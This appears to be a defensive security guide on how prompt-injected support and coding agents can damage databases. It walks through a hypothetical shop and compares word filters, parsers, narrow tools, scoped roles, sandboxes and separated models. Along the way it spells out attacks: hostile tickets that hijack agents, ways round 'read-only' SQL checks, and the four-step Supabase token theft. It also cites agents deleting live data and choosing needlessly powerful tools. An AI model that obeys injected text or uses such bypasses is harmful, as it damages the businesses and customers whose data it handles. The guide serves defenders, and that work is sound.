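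Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The older figures may not apply to these models, and a newer model will not necessarily do better. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Jailbreaking is a different attack from injection, but the case shows that a new release can be less resistant to attack than an earlier one.

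### Repeated exposure

An agent that reads tickets all year gives attackers many chances. Suppose each exposure to hostile text succeeds with probability p, and the exposures are independent. The agent resists one exposure with probability 1 − p and resists all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, that is 1 − 0.37, or about 63%.

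| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 2.3% (upper limit for Sonnet 4.6 in LogJack) | 21% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red) | 32% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Sonnet 4.6 is in the table even though its observed hijack rate was 0%, because 160 trials cannot show that the true rate is zero. Shah's 95% confidence interval extends to 2.3%. A model with a true rate of 2.3% would get through 160 trials without being hijacked about one time in 40.

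The real limit may be higher, because the calculation treats the 160 trials as independent when they were 32 texts, each run five times. If a model always responded to the same text in the same way, the repeats would add no information, and zero failures in 32 trials would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 10.9%.

#### Why independence is a simplification

The formula greatly overestimates the risk from repeated attempts against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface. With a success rate of 17.8% per attempt, it predicts a 79% chance of a breach after eight attempts and 98% after 20, but in Anthropic's test the rate was only 78.6% after 200. This is probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard, so retrying the hard ones achieved little. In an extreme case where one hostile text in ten always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is 10%, but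 an attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 10% chance of success.

The formula can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure will raise p over time, as the adaptive attacks did. Successes can also cluster. If 1,000 shops use the same model with the same instructions, a text that works on one will probably work on many others, so the shops could go months without a loss and then suffer hundreds in a day.

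Because the true number of hostile tickets is unknown, the table is most useful for comparing models under the same assumption.

### How much is a better model worth?

Suppose the shop receives 20 hostile tickets a year, each as effective as GPT-Red's average attempt. If its agent used GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula would give a 54% chance of at least one success in a year. Switching to GPT-6 Astra would lower that to 4% without any redesign.

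A better model also reduces risks that permissions cannot, such as a support agent drafting a misleading reply. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions, such as losing data, in realistic workplace tests. This would reduce damage from accidents as well as from attacks.

But the model's refusal rate affects only how often an attack succeeds. In the shop, a single successful attack could still delete the orders and their backups, whichever model is in use.

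Testing cannot easily make up for this. To keep the yearly chance of a successful attack below 1% with 1,000 hostile tickets, the shop would need a model that obeys only about 1 in 100,000 of them. Showing that with 95% confidence would take around 300,000 independent trials without a successful attack, and the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test. Nasr and colleagues likewise argue that failing to break a defence in an evaluation does not prove that the defence is robust.

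The acceptable rate depends on what the agent can do. At 0.21%, the shop could reasonably let its agent draft replies, since staff can correct a bad one. The same rate is too high for an agent that can delete the only backups.

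## Does checking each command before it runs stop harmful writes?

A model that obeys only one hostile ticket in 1,000 will eventually send a harmful command. Many developers therefore add parameter validation, in which ordinary code checks each tool call before it runs. The code applies the same rule to every command, however persuasive the ticket's wording is.

How well this works depends on what the code has to judge. An order number is easy to check. An SQL statement is a small program, and code that inspects one has to work out what the database will do with it. Developers use four main kinds of check:

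| Check | A command runs if |
|---|---|
| Forbidden words | It contains no word from a list, such as DELETE |
| First word | It begins with SELECT, the SQL word for reading data |
| Full parse | A parser breaks it into its grammatical parts and finds only permitted ones |
| Narrow tool | The model writes no SQL and supplies only a few values, each of which passes its own test |

The best evidence on the first three comes from MCP servers that connect agents to databases. Many offer a "read-only mode", which is supposed to let an agent read data without changing it, but researchers have broken this mode in several servers. Narrow tools avoid most of these failures, although an attacker can still misuse the actions they permit.

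### Lists of forbidden words

AWS publishes an open-source MCP server for the PostgreSQL database. In read-only mode, the server rejected any statement that contained a word from a list associated with changing data. AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a bulletin published on 4 September, that the list was incomplete. An attacker could put crafted SQL into material that a user's agent would process, and so change data through a connection meant to be read-only.

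HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* explains one of the gaps. PostgreSQL lets users change a session's settings with either a command or a function. The filter's list included the command, but the filter matched only whole words, so it missed the function, whose name contains the same word within a longer one. An agent that was supposed to have read-only access could therefore change settings that operators relied on for protection. The corrected version also handles quoted names, which the filter had previously missed.

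Five days after the first bulletin, AWS disclosed a more serious flaw in the same server. PostgreSQL's command for copying data can pass that data to another program on the database's machine. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), an attacker could use this feature to run operating-system commands while the server was in its default read-only mode. The attack worked only on self-hosted databases where the agent's database account had administrator rights or a specific right to start programs.

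The company's MCP server for MySQL, another common database, had a similar weakness. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reports that an attacker could bypass the check by inserting comments into a forbidden statement.

A word list fails because SQL offers several ways to do most things, and whoever writes the list has to think of all of them. The list can also block harmless requests. If the shop's agent searched for tickets containing the phrase "delete my account", a simple filter would block the search. To avoid that, the filter has to recognise quoted text, which requires some parsing.

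### Testing how a statement begins

A simpler check accepts only statements that begin with SELECT. The company ExecuteAutomation used it in an MCP server for several types of database. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-59333, gives two reasons the check was inadequate.

One problem was that the driver, the library that passes commands to the database, accepted several statements in a single string. The check covered only the beginning of the string, but the database ran all of it.

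Even a single SELECT can also have side effects, because it can call functions. Some are stored procedures, routines that a database's developers have saved for later use and that may update records. Others are built in for administrators. In the advisory's demonstration, a query that began with SELECT stopped another user's long-running query. A database with no stored procedures could still lose service this way.

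The advisory's severity score of 8.1 out of 10 is based on a serious loss of confidentiality and availability but no loss of integrity. The score looks too low, since the advisory describes read operations that update data.

ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and MySQL databases, checked each query for words on a forbidden list and also tested its first word. Sawicki's *CVE-2026-48774* describes getting past both checks with a harmless read followed by a command to rename a table. The word for renaming was not on the list. The attack worked on all three releases Sawicki tested.

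ProxySQL's response contained only the result of the harmless read, so an agent or user who relied on it would not have known that anything had changed. Any application that used the table's old name would then have failed. The second check added little protection because neither check tested for a second statement.

A check can also miss an argument. The security company Akamai found this flaw in the MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data. The server's query tool took five arguments, including the query and a database name. The server checked the query but not the name, which it then placed in front of the query, so an attacker could enter whole SQL statements in place of the name.

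### Read-only transactions

Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL relied on read-only transactions instead of inspecting the SQL. A transaction is a group of commands that a database treats as a unit. If it is read-only, PostgreSQL refuses every write until the transaction ends. The server opened a read-only transaction, ran the model's SQL and then rolled the transaction back.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) shows how an attacker could escape the server's transaction. The driver accepted several statements at once, as in the ExecuteAutomation case, so an attacker could get the model to send a command that ended the transaction, followed by one that deleted every table. The server's rollback could not undo the deletion because the transaction had already ended. In Datadog's example, a chatbot user presents the request as preparation for a database migration.

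PostgreSQL enforced the read-only rule correctly, but the SQL it received could turn the rule off. Datadog's fix sends the model's SQL as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to one command. The model still writes the whole command, as it does with Neuron's tools, but it can no longer add a second one.

A researcher reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, eight days after the server's first release, and Datadog reported it again in April 2025. Anthropic fixed the source code on 29 May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but left the vulnerable package available. In August 2025, people were still downloading the package about 21,000 times a week.

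The developers of pgAdmin, a popular program for managing PostgreSQL databases, later made the same mistake in its AI assistant. Debian's *CVE-2026-12045* describes an attacker who plants text in a database and waits for the assistant to read it. The injected SQL then ends the read-only transaction and runs with the permissions of the person using pgAdmin, who is often an administrator. OSV's *CVE-2026-12045* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.4.

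### Parsing the whole statement

pgAdmin's developers responded by adding a parser. Version 9.16 ran the model's SQL only if sqlparse, a library for analysing SQL, found exactly one statement in it and that statement did not start or end a transaction.

This also failed, as OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026) explains. The sqlparse library and PostgreSQL had different rules for where quoted text ends. An attacker could therefore write input that sqlparse classified as a single read but PostgreSQL ran as four statements, one of which ended the read-only transaction.

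The first fix set the driver to use a prepared statement, as Datadog's fix does, but that option has no effect under pgAdmin's default settings. The final fix, in version 9.17, changes the setting on the assistant's own connection. PostgreSQL now rejects any text that contains more than one command, so the protection no longer depends on another program counting the commands correctly.

Even if a server counts statements correctly, a single statement can still do harm. Postgres MCP Pro, another server for PostgreSQL, had a restricted mode that parsed each query and checked its functions against a list of permitted ones. According to VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function*, the check skipped functions in the FROM clause, which names the source of the data, so an attacker could use one there to read files on the database's machine. Stealing files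 doesn't directly damage anything, but they can contain passwords that would let the attacker make changes elsewhere.

In *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security*, Callahan (2026) argues that operators treated an application check as if it were a database limit. The restricted mode was supposed to make a separate read-only database account unnecessary. An account without permission to read files would have blocked the attack despite the gap in the parser check.

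Even a perfect parser can identify a function's name but not what the function does, so a stored procedure with a harmless-sounding name could update a table. A list of permitted functions prevents this only if someone has examined every function on it.

Read-only checks also don't help when an agent's job includes writing. If the shop's agent may update orders, an update to the right customer's order has the same syntax as an update to a stranger's. A parser could require each update to specify a single order, but it would also need the identity of the customer the agent was serving.

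### How common are these flaws?

In *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, Hildebrand (2026) examined 19 SQL servers that promised read-only access and found flaws in 18 of them, spending no more than 30 minutes on each. Hildebrand warns that an attacker could use a customer-service chatbot connected to such a server to change product prices or users' passwords.

Hildebrand's count is more relevant than Akamai's to someone choosing a read-only SQL server, although 19 servers are a small sample. Akamai's results look much better. It reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an automated tool and reported vulnerabilities in the servers of three projects. But its review covered servers of every kind, many of which may never handle SQL, while Hildebrand looked only at servers that come with a specific promise about it. An automated search can also miss flaws that a person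 would find.

Researchers found all of these flaws, which does not show that anyone has used them in an attack. HOL notes that the AWS disclosure was not a claim of active exploitation. An attacker would also need the model to pass on an odd-looking statement unaltered, which newer models may often refuse to do. The greater danger is that a developer who trusts read-only mode may feel safe giving the agent an owner's credential, in which case a single gap in the check exposes the whole database.

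### Why AWS recommends a minimal database role

A database role is an account with its own set of permissions. Both AWS bulletins on the PostgreSQL server describe a dedicated role with only the privileges it needs as "the strongest control", because the database then enforces the limit "regardless of what SQL reaches it". The bulletin on the MySQL server describes read-only mode as a "best-effort safeguard" and the database user's permissions as the effective boundary.

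The flaws themselves support this view, although AWS has an interest in it because it makes customers responsible for safe configuration. The copying command could start other programs only if the agent's role had permission to do so. If the role had been read-only, the escape from Anthropic's transaction would not have deleted any tables, because PostgreSQL would have rejected the command even after the transaction ended.

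A word list must cover every harmful statement, and a parser must interpret statements exactly as the database does. A database role requires neither, because PostgreSQL checks permissions after it has interpreted a statement, so the check and the execution use the same interpretation. AWS still recommends keeping the word list as a second layer.

Minimal permissions do not prevent every kind of disruption. Datadog found that Anthropic's server reused database connections for different calls. An attacker without write permission could set the time limit for queries on a connection to one millisecond. Other users' queries on that connection would then fail until the server replaced it. Datadog's fix therefore also discards the connection after each call.

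Databases can also have flaws. In November 2026, researchers at the security company depthfirst demonstrated ways to take over servers running several major databases. Antipov's *MySQL ошиблась всего на один байт. Его превратили в полноценный RCE* (2026) reports that an account with almost no rights could be enough. The Hacker News' *Researcher Demonstrates Database RCE Exploits Affecting PostgreSQL, MySQL and Oracle* (2026) reports that no one had observed attacks using these methods. Operators who rely on database permissions need to keep the database software up to date and have a reason not to let a model send it arbitrary SQL.

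### Narrow tools

With a narrow tool, developers write the SQL in advance and the model supplies only a few values, so parameterised queries protect the database as they do on an ordinary website.

The tool loses that protection if it pastes values into the command instead. Trend Micro found this error in an MCP server for SQLite, a small database that many applications include. In its example, customers submit tickets through a web form and a support agent reads them from the database. An attacker could use SQL injection to hijack the agent.

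Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a commercial version of the narrow approach. The server offers seven data tools, including ones that read, create, update and delete records. The model chooses a tool and fills in its fields, and ordinary software builds the SQL by fixed rules. An administrator decides which tables the agent can use, and which operations and fields are open to each role. No tool changes the database's structure, so the agent cannot delete a table unless it runs a stored procedure that does so.

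Microsoft ruled out model-written SQL mainly because it was not reliable enough. A model is most likely to make subtle mistakes in complex queries, which are the ones users most want help with.

A narrowly defined tool can still grant too much authority. All seven of Microsoft's tools are on by default, including the one that deletes records. The simplified example in the announcement gives anonymous users every permission on a customer table. An attacker could make an agent configured this way delete customer records, though not the table itself.

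The database company Cockroach Labs asks users to approve reading and writing separately when they connect an agent to its MCP server. Even with write permission, the agent can't use commands that delete or empty a table. Leaving out an operation is simpler than checking for its misuse, provided no other tool can produce the same effect.

### A narrow tool for the shop

Suppose the shop removes the tool that runs any SQL and gives its support agent one that sets an order's status. The model supplies an order number and a new status. The tool's code then does the following:

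1. It checks that the order number is a whole number and that the status is "on hold", "cancelled" or "refund approved".
2. It takes the customer's ID from the logged-in account that opened the ticket. The model cannot supply or change this ID.
3. It looks up the order and rejects the request unless the order belongs to that customer.
4. It checks that the change is possible. For example, no one can cancel an order that has already been delivered.
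5. It runs an update that the developers wrote in advance. The update specifies both the order number and the customer's ID, so it can change at most one order.

The second and third steps form the ownership check, which works only if an attacker can't choose the ID. If the model supplied the ID, an attacker could write someone else's in the ticket. The same kind of lie worked in the job marketplace, where user 1 got past a privacy rule by claiming to be user 2. The check would also fail if the shop identified customers by an email address that anyone could type into a form.

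The agent needs a second tool to look up orders, with the same ownership check. With 2,000,000 orders and 200,000 customers, the average customer has 10 orders. A hostile ticket can now make the agent change about 10 orders, all of them the sender's own, instead of all 2,000,000.

| What a hostile ticket requests | Result with the new tools |
|---|---|
| Delete the table of orders | Impossible, because no tool does it |
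| Change every order at once | Impossible, because each call changes one order |
| Cancel another customer's order | Blocked by the ownership check |
| Set an invented status | Blocked by the list of allowed values |
| Delete the backups | Still possible until the shop removes the cloud token |
| Approve a refund that the sender is not owed | Allowed |
| Draft a misleading reply | Allowed |

The refund is the most expensive of the remaining problems. Suppose a customer receives a $900 camera in perfect condition, then sends a ticket with hidden instructions to approve a refund. The order number is valid, the status is on the list and the order belongs to the sender, so every check passes and the shop pays a refund it doesn't owe.

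More code can narrow this gap, for example by blocking a refund until the warehouse has recorded the camera's return. But if a customer writes that the camera arrived broken, the database may contain nothing that confirms or refutes it. The refund then depends on judgement, and the shop has to choose who decides.

An honest customer can also be the victim. They might paste a scammer's message into a ticket to ask whether it is genuine, and the message might contain an instruction to cancel the customer's latest order. The ownership check will allow the cancellation because the order belongs to the person who opened the ticket.

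Each argument that the shop adds needs its own limit. In OpenAI's vending-machine test, an ownership check would have blocked the order cancellation, but only a minimum price would have blocked the price cut. Free text is harder to limit. If the shop let the agent add a delivery note to an order, checking types or allowed values could not reliably distinguish a real note from an instruction aimed at the dispatch agent. Restricting the agent to fixed phrases, such as "leave with a neighbour", would keep such instructions out of the note.

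The new tools still connect to the database with the owner's credential. If the developers forget to check one argument, as happened with Apache Doris, an attacker might regain access to every table. A role that can only read orders and update their status would limit the damage from such a mistake.

### The cost in flexibility

The old tool could handle requests that nobody had anticipated. If a customer asked the shop to combine two orders and send them to a new address, the agent could write the SQL to do it. With the new tools, the agent has to pass that request to a member of staff or wait for a developer to build another tool. Summers and colleagues raised this objection to such designs.

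Datadog's researchers say they would not have let users run arbitrary SQL in a traditional application, but they acknowledge that agents often need more open-ended tools. An analyst exploring sales data with an agent may ask a different question every few minutes, and a fixed set of queries would not cover them all.

Adding a tool for every request also adds tool descriptions to the model's context, and Microsoft warns that too many of them leave less room for the task. Its seven general tools keep the number of descriptions small regardless of the size of the database, but a general tool for updating records cannot include a rule such as "refund only after a return". For such cases, Microsoft lets developers turn stored procedures into custom tools with their own validation.

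The shop can make a different choice for each agent. Support requests are repetitive, so a few narrow tools would probably cover most of them, and staff could handle the rest. An agent that helps managers analyse sales could keep writing its own SQL if it used a read-only role on a separate copy of the data. A harmful query could still slow that copy down or produce a misleading report, but it could not change a customer's order.

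## How far do permissions and sandboxes limit the damage?

If developers forget to check one of a narrow tool's arguments, the tool no longer protects the shop, because it still connects with the owner's credential. Permissions and sandboxes can still limit the damage, but they restrict different things.

Permissions determine what a database or cloud service will do for whoever presents a credential. A sandbox confines a program on the machine where it runs. Suppose the shop moves its support agent into a container, a common kind of sandbox, which hides every other file and program on the server. The agent still has to look up orders, so the operator leaves the database connection open and supplies a password. A command to delete the orders table travels over the same connection as a lookup. The database, which runs on another machine, accepts the password and deletes the table, even though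 the container has worked as designed.

The reverse also holds. A read-only database role would not stop a coding agent from erasing the laptop it runs on.

### The same request with a broad and a narrow credential

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how a narrower credential changes the outcome once a model has obeyed an attacker. In 128 scenarios, an agent read hostile text while working with files, calendars, mail or payments. When a model responded to that text, the test software saved its request, reset the service, and sent the identical request under one broad credential and three narrow ones. Any difference in outcome therefore came from the permissions, not from variation in the model's behavior between runs.

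The five models made 6,374 valid decisions after reading hostile text, and 2,054 of those were requests outside the user's task. With the broad credential, the service carried out 1,649 of these requests, and the rest failed for other reasons. Harmful actions made up 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions, depending on the model. With the narrow credentials, there were no harmful actions for any of the five models, and the service never refused a request that the task permitted.

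Hagverdiyev points out that any correctly enforced permission should produce a result of zero. The models were small, and the researcher wrote each task's permissions by hand, knowing what the task required. An agent can also misuse the actions that narrow permissions allow. In an earlier pilot, an agent with a narrow credential made the same legitimate payment twice.

### Tables, columns and rows

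Databases have offered narrow permissions for decades. An administrator can let a role read one table, update another and delete from neither. Permissions can also apply to individual columns. In an example from *Row Security Policies*, a page in PostgreSQL's official documentation, a user named Alice can update some columns of a table, such as her real name, but not her user name.

Row-level security makes the database test a condition on every row. One part of the condition limits which existing rows a role can read or change, and another limits what a row can contain after the change. PostgreSQL normally tests the condition before anything in the query itself, so an attacker can't get around it by wording the query cleverly. If an administrator turns on row-level security without writing a policy, the role can't access any rows.

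When Alice tries to rename the administrator, PostgreSQL reports zero rows updated, not an error. An agent could easily mistake that for success and tell a customer that an order is cancelled when it isn't, and a security team that watches only for errors would miss the attempt. The software around the agent should therefore check the number of rows updated.

Several things escape these policies:

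- Superusers, and roles with a special bypass attribute, ignore them.
- A table's owner normally ignores them too. An administrator can make the owner subject to the policies, but the owner can switch row-level security off again.
- The command that empties a whole table is not subject to them, so the role must not have permission to use it.

AWS advises against connecting an agent as a superuser or as a database cluster's master user. These roles can read stored credentials and end other users' sessions.

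A policy also needs a trustworthy source for the customer's identity. PostgreSQL's examples give each person a database role, which is awkward for a shop with 200,000 customers, so applications often store the customer's ID in a session setting that the policy reads. This is safe while the model only fills in the fields of a narrow tool, but a model that writes its own SQL could change the setting and get another customer's access. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views* describes a database feature, built for model-written queries, that lets developers limit which tables, columns and rows can be read for each user.

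### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases and publishes an MCP server for them. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis showed how that server could expose a database even with row-level security on. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) and Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks* describe the set-up, a support system much like the shop's. Customers could see only their own tickets, and support staff could see the tickets assigned to them or their team. Neither group could open a table of tokens for connected services.

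The developers' coding assistant, Cursor, connected with a credential called service_role, which row-level security does not restrict. The attack took four steps:

1. The attacker filed a support ticket containing instructions for the assistant.
2. A developer asked the assistant to list the latest tickets.
3. The assistant read the ticket and then, as instructed, the table of tokens.
4. It inserted the tokens into the ticket as a new message, where the attacker could read them.

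A support worker fooled by the same ticket could not have carried out its instructions, but the assistant could, because its credential bypassed every access policy in the database. The demonstrated attack stole tokens, but it needed write access to do so, and the attacker might have been able to use those tokens to make changes in other services. The same credential would also have let the assistant delete data if the ticket had contained instructions to do so.

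Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that the company's server does not bypass row-level security, which stays "fully enforced", though the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. The database does enforce its policies, but a policy that exempts the agent's role does not contain the agent. Supabase also stated that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. It had already tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using classifiers to detect dangerous content, and it concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it.

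Supabase's current server has a read-only mode that runs the model's SQL as a read-only database user, so PostgreSQL rejects any writes. This would have blocked the fourth step above. Developers can also restrict the server to one project. Supabase recommends both settings, and its dashboard fills them in, but if a developer enters the server's address without them, the agent can reach every project in the organisation and write to it.

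### Whose credential, and for how long?

*Secure RAG Pipeline as a Data Access Layer* (2026), published by ISC2, an association of security professionals, calls a common version of this design flaw "collapsed identity". A user logs in to the AI application, but the application queries the database through one service account with broad access, so the database cannot apply that user's access limits.

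The usual remedy is to have the model act under the user's own identity. This works when the user has few permissions, as a customer does. It would have helped less in the Supabase case if the developer's own account could read the tokens, which is likely. It is safer to follow the rule David C repeated, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. In the shop's case, the model would have the permissions of the customer who opened the ticket, not those of the employee who checks the reply.

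The identity also has to stay attached to each call. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examined MCP servers and found that the more common pattern was to obtain authorisation once and reuse it. A later caller can then act with access that someone else approved.

Credentials that expire address a different problem, which is unneeded tokens left within an agent's reach. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), coding agents keep credentials in environment variables and configuration files. Every tool, sub-agent and MCP server that the agent starts inherits them. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, and the shop's cloud token is left over from a maintenance task that ended long ago. A token issued only for that task would have expired when the task ended. Expiry would probably have stopped the Cline attack too, because at least a week passed between the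 likely theft of the publishing token and its use.

But the credential is still valid when an injection arrives during the task, and the PocketOS deletion took an estimated nine seconds. Binding a token to its holder doesn't help either, because a hijacked agent is still the rightful holder. One of Hagverdiyev's narrow credentials also required proof that the caller held a private key, and it prevented no more harm than the ordinary narrow one.

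Separate accounts for test and production contain both accidents and attacks, provided that nothing in the test environment can reach production. PocketOS had a staging environment, but a token readable from it could delete the live database. Supabase advises against ever connecting an agent directly to production data, and recommends using a development copy or anonymised records instead. It concedes that many people who build software with AI have no separate environments and develop on the live database. The advice suits coding agents well, but a shop cannot follow it for a support agent, which has to work on real orders.

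### What a sandbox confines

The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits, so they apply to every program the agent starts. *Permission Denied* (2026) introduces a test of coding agents under such limits. It groups the limits into three kinds: which files a program can reach, which network addresses it can contact, and whether it runs with administrator rights. Each can be open, restricted or locked.

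File isolation gives the agent a working folder and hides the rest of the machine. It would have contained the June 2025 accident in which Cursor erased a developer's computer. It also blocks access to credentials stored elsewhere and to the configuration files that a self-copying injection relies on to persist. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped such an attack completely.

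Many operators add a list of permitted commands. These lists have the same weakness as lists of forbidden SQL words, because one permitted program can do many things. An operator who permits psql, PostgreSQL's command-line program, also permits every SQL statement that the database role allows.

Limits on outbound traffic can do more to protect the shop. If the support agent's container can contact only the database, the leftover cloud token is useless from inside it, because the command to delete the backups never reaches the cloud provider. But an address filter protects only services that the agent doesn't need, because it can't block deletions while allowing lookups in the same database.

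### OpenClaw with and without Docker

Van hamme and colleagues scored this difference in the booking-platform case of *MATRA* (May 2026), where the agent is OpenClaw. They compared the default installation, which has no sandbox, with one that runs the agent's commands in a Docker container without network access. The scores are expert judgements that combine likelihood and impact on a scale from 1 to 9.

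| Scenario | No sandbox | With Docker | What lowers the score to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile customer steals customer records | 9 | 9 | A list of permitted email recipients, and removal of links that carry data |
| A hostile web page makes the agent overload the database | 9 | 9 | Limits on query time, query cost and connections |
| The agent's own faulty update corrupts bookings | 6 | 6 | A read-only database role |

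In the theft scenario, the container blocked a command that uploads data to the attacker's server. The score did not change because the method assumes that an attacker takes the easiest route left, and OpenClaw's messaging tool and browser run outside the container. The agent could still email the records or put them in the address of an image in a Telegram message, and the developer's app would load the image without a click.

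In the overload scenario, an injected instruction makes the agent run a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. A read-only role would permit this query, which can use up the database's capacity and take the platform down for every customer. A time limit on queries stops it. The researchers write that Docker "does not help" with either database scenario, since the agent must be able to reach the database.

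Much of the result depends on that last assumption. The modelled agent reaches the database by running psql inside the container. A container with no network access could not connect to a database on another machine, so the scores apply to an operator who leaves some route open. Most operators would need to leave one open for the agent to do its job.

### A scoped role for the shop

Suppose the shop gives the support agent's tools a new database role in place of the owner's credential. The role can read orders and update only their status column. A row policy lets it read only the orders of the customer who opened the ticket, and change only those placed in the last 30 days, the shop's return period. The policy also limits the new status to the three values the narrow tool accepts. Ordinary software around the agent sets the customer's ID from the logged-in account before the model reads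 anything.

Take a customer with 10 orders, three of them recent.

| | Owner's credential | Scoped role |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the agent can change | 2,000,000 | 3 |
| What it can change in them | Everything | The status, to one of three values |
| Delete orders or whole tables | Yes | No |
| Switch off row-level security | Yes | No |

Some of these limits usefully repeat checks in the narrow tool. If a developer forgets the ownership check in the tool's code, the database still blocks access to another customer's order. A worse bug might let an attacker run any SQL and bypass the row policy by changing the stored customer ID. The attacker could then change the status of any recent order, but could not delete orders or alter anything older than 30 days.

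The shop still has to revoke the cloud token, which is a separate credential. The role also does not prevent an undeserved refund on one of the three orders.

### The April 2026 government guidance

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US tell organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agencies include CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and the NSA, which announced the guidance on 30 April (NSA, 2026).

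Their more specific recommendations cover most of the controls above:

- Each agent gets its own identity and keys, with the minimum permissions for its task.
- Credentials expire when the job is complete, and high-impact actions need one issued for the occasion.
- A central service checks authorisation for each request as it happens, not only at start-up.
- Agents cannot change their own privileges or write to the logs.
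- High-risk agents run in separate, isolated environments.

One of the document's invented scenarios resembles the shop. An organisation gives a support-ticket agent broad access at start-up and adds an outside scheduling component without reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. In another scenario, a company lets an agent that installs software updates write anywhere on its file systems. An insider asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs.

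The guidance is advisory and contains no measurements of how well any control works. Its two main instructions are also in tension, because an organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have little need for special credentials for high-impact actions. The agencies presumably expect many readers to ignore the low-risk limit, and they note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

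### Do useful agents need broad access?

Narrow permissions make an agent less flexible, just as narrow tools do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that agents are valuable because they can work flexibly, which tempts developers to give them a wide range of tools and credentials at the start. A developer who has watched an agent with a narrow role fail a few times will probably widen the role. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that broad permissions help an agent finish its tasks but leave spare authority that an injected instruction can use. Models don't reliably leave that authority unused, either. In a test the paper cites, six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

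An agent may need many permissions over a year but only a few for any one task, so software can grant them task by task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that ordinary permissions are too coarse for this, because they can allow an agent to make transfers but can't limit it to transferring $100 to Bob. The paper's system, PAuth, derives that kind of specific permission from the user's request. Hagverdiyev reports that 71 of 100 tasks ran without interruption as users had originally worded them, and all 100 did after the researchers made the wording more precise. All 634 hostile calls led to a request for the user's permission, which protects the user only if they refuse.

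*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested permission limits on office tasks at an invented company with six departments. It covered 15 possible permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email, and counted the riskiest three times as much as the safest when measuring exposure. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions reduced this weighted exposure by 27.9%. Adding a small classifier that read each task and predicted which permissions it required increased the reduction to 84.4%.

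The classifier also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks. Noyan had set 10% in advance as the limit for real use, and no version tested met it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small classifier. The 84.4% figure also somewhat overstates the classifier's benefit, because it counts every permission removed, including the ones the agent needed.

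The objection is partly right. With per-task permissions, when the classifier is too strict, either the task fails or a person has to step in.

Letting a model set the permissions also creates a security problem. The classifier reads a description of the task, and Noyan acknowledges that it will grant too much if an attacker has tampered with that description. In a support system, the ticket is the description, so an attacker can write it directly. The shop can avoid this by setting permissions from its own records, which show who opened the ticket and which orders that person placed. A coding agent asked to "fix the login problem" has no such record, so someone or something has to guess which files, services and credentials the job will need.

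## Can untrusted text be kept from choosing the action?

Under the scoped role, a hostile ticket can only cause a handful of orders to be set to one of three statuses. Its text can still determine which of these changes is made, because the same model reads the ticket and requests the tool calls. Several designs separate these jobs, so that the component that reads outside text has no tools and the component with tools never reads that text.

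### A reader without tools

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an early design of this kind. It has three parts:

- The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. It never sees outside text.
- The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. The design assumes that an attacker could take control of it at any moment.
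- The controller is ordinary software. It runs the tools and stores outside text in named variables.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it in a variable and returns only the variable's name. The privileged model then requests a summary of the variable's contents. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary in a second variable and displays it to the user when the privileged model requests it. If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model receives it, and that model can't delete anything.

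The quarantined model may pass an answer to the privileged model only if software can verify it, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed list of categories. A free-text answer could carry the injection to the privileged model.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection fails if a single programming mistake lets outside text reach the privileged model, or if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into their own request.

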